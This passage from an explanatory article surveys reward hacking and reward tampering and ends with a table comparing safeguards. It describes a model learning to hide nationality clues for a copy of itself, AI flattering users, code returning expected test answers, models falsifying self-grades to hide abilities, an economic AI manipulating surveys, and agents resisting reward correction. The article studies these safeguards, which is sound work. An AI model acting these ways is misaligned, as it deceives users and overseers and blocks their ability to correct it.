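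Another experiment shows how easily the protection can fail. The model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide clues about nationality in its choice of words, and short-sighted training did not. But when short-sighted training based its approval of a rewritten application on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading it, the model learned to hide clues for the copy. For the protection to work, approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer rather than on the step's outcome.

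A drawback of that requirement is that an agent trained this way would probably never learn a move as surprising as AlphaGo's move 37. The method also does not prevent tricks that need only one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that returns the expected test answers. The researchers thought the systems of early 2025 did not need it and proposed it as preparation for much more capable ones.

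Even if designers remove the motive to tamper with reward from training, the trained system may still have it. Everitt and colleagues consider only the objective that designers set, not the possibility that a trained network pursues a goal of its own. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* raises a similar concern about models that grade themselves. Even when the grade does not affect reward, a future model might falsify it to hide an ability or influence how people use the model.

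### A secure score for the wrong thing

A tamper-proof target counter would not have stopped the CoastRunners boat from circling its lagoon. Kumar and colleagues describe an AI that manages an economy and is rewarded based on indicators such as unemployment and inflation. It might hijack this reward by influencing the surveys that produce the figures. Secure surveys would prevent that, but Kumar and colleagues note that even a long list of indicators would probably omit something important, which the AI might then sacrifice. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs do not settle how to specify a good reward function.

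Protecting the reward process can also make a bad objective last longer. If the boat agent evaluated future outcomes with its current reward function and considered possible changes to that function when planning, it would have a reason to avoid developers who wanted to add points for finishing the race. The table compares the main safeguards for both routes.

| Safeguard | Literal satisfaction | Reward hijacking |
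|---|---|---|
| Reward model, frozen after training | Addresses gaps that people's judgements reveal; leaves open errors in the learned reward | Leaves open |
| Reward model with continuing feedback | Addresses errors as people notice them | Can worsen, by giving the agent a motive to influence people |
| Side-effect penalties | Address large or lasting damage; leave open small, reversible faults | Leave open small acts such as covering a camera |
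| Quantilisation | Addresses shortcuts that people rarely take | Addresses tampering that people rarely attempt |
| Isolation of the scorer | Leaves open weak scoring rules | Addresses, until the agent finds a way round |
| Penalty for detected tampering | Leaves open | Addresses what the detector catches; can worsen, by teaching evasion |
| Current reward function, planning around changes | Can worsen, because the agent resists correction | Addresses the motive to install a new function; leaves open false inputs and avoiding correction |
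| Current reward function, ignoring changes | Leaves open, but gives the agent no reason to resist correction | Addresses the motive to change the function; leaves open false inputs |
| Uninfluenceable learning | Addresses in part; leaves open wrong assumptions about people | Addresses corrupted feedback; leaves open pressure on people for information |
| Belief-based rewards | Leave open | Address false inputs, if the reward function reads the beliefs correctly |
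| Decoupled approval | Leaves open mistaken approval | Addresses tampering that raises all scores equally; leaves open tampering that favours itself |
| Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval | Addresses loopholes that need several steps; leaves open single-step ones | Addresses tampering that pays off later; leaves open immediate manipulation of the overseer |
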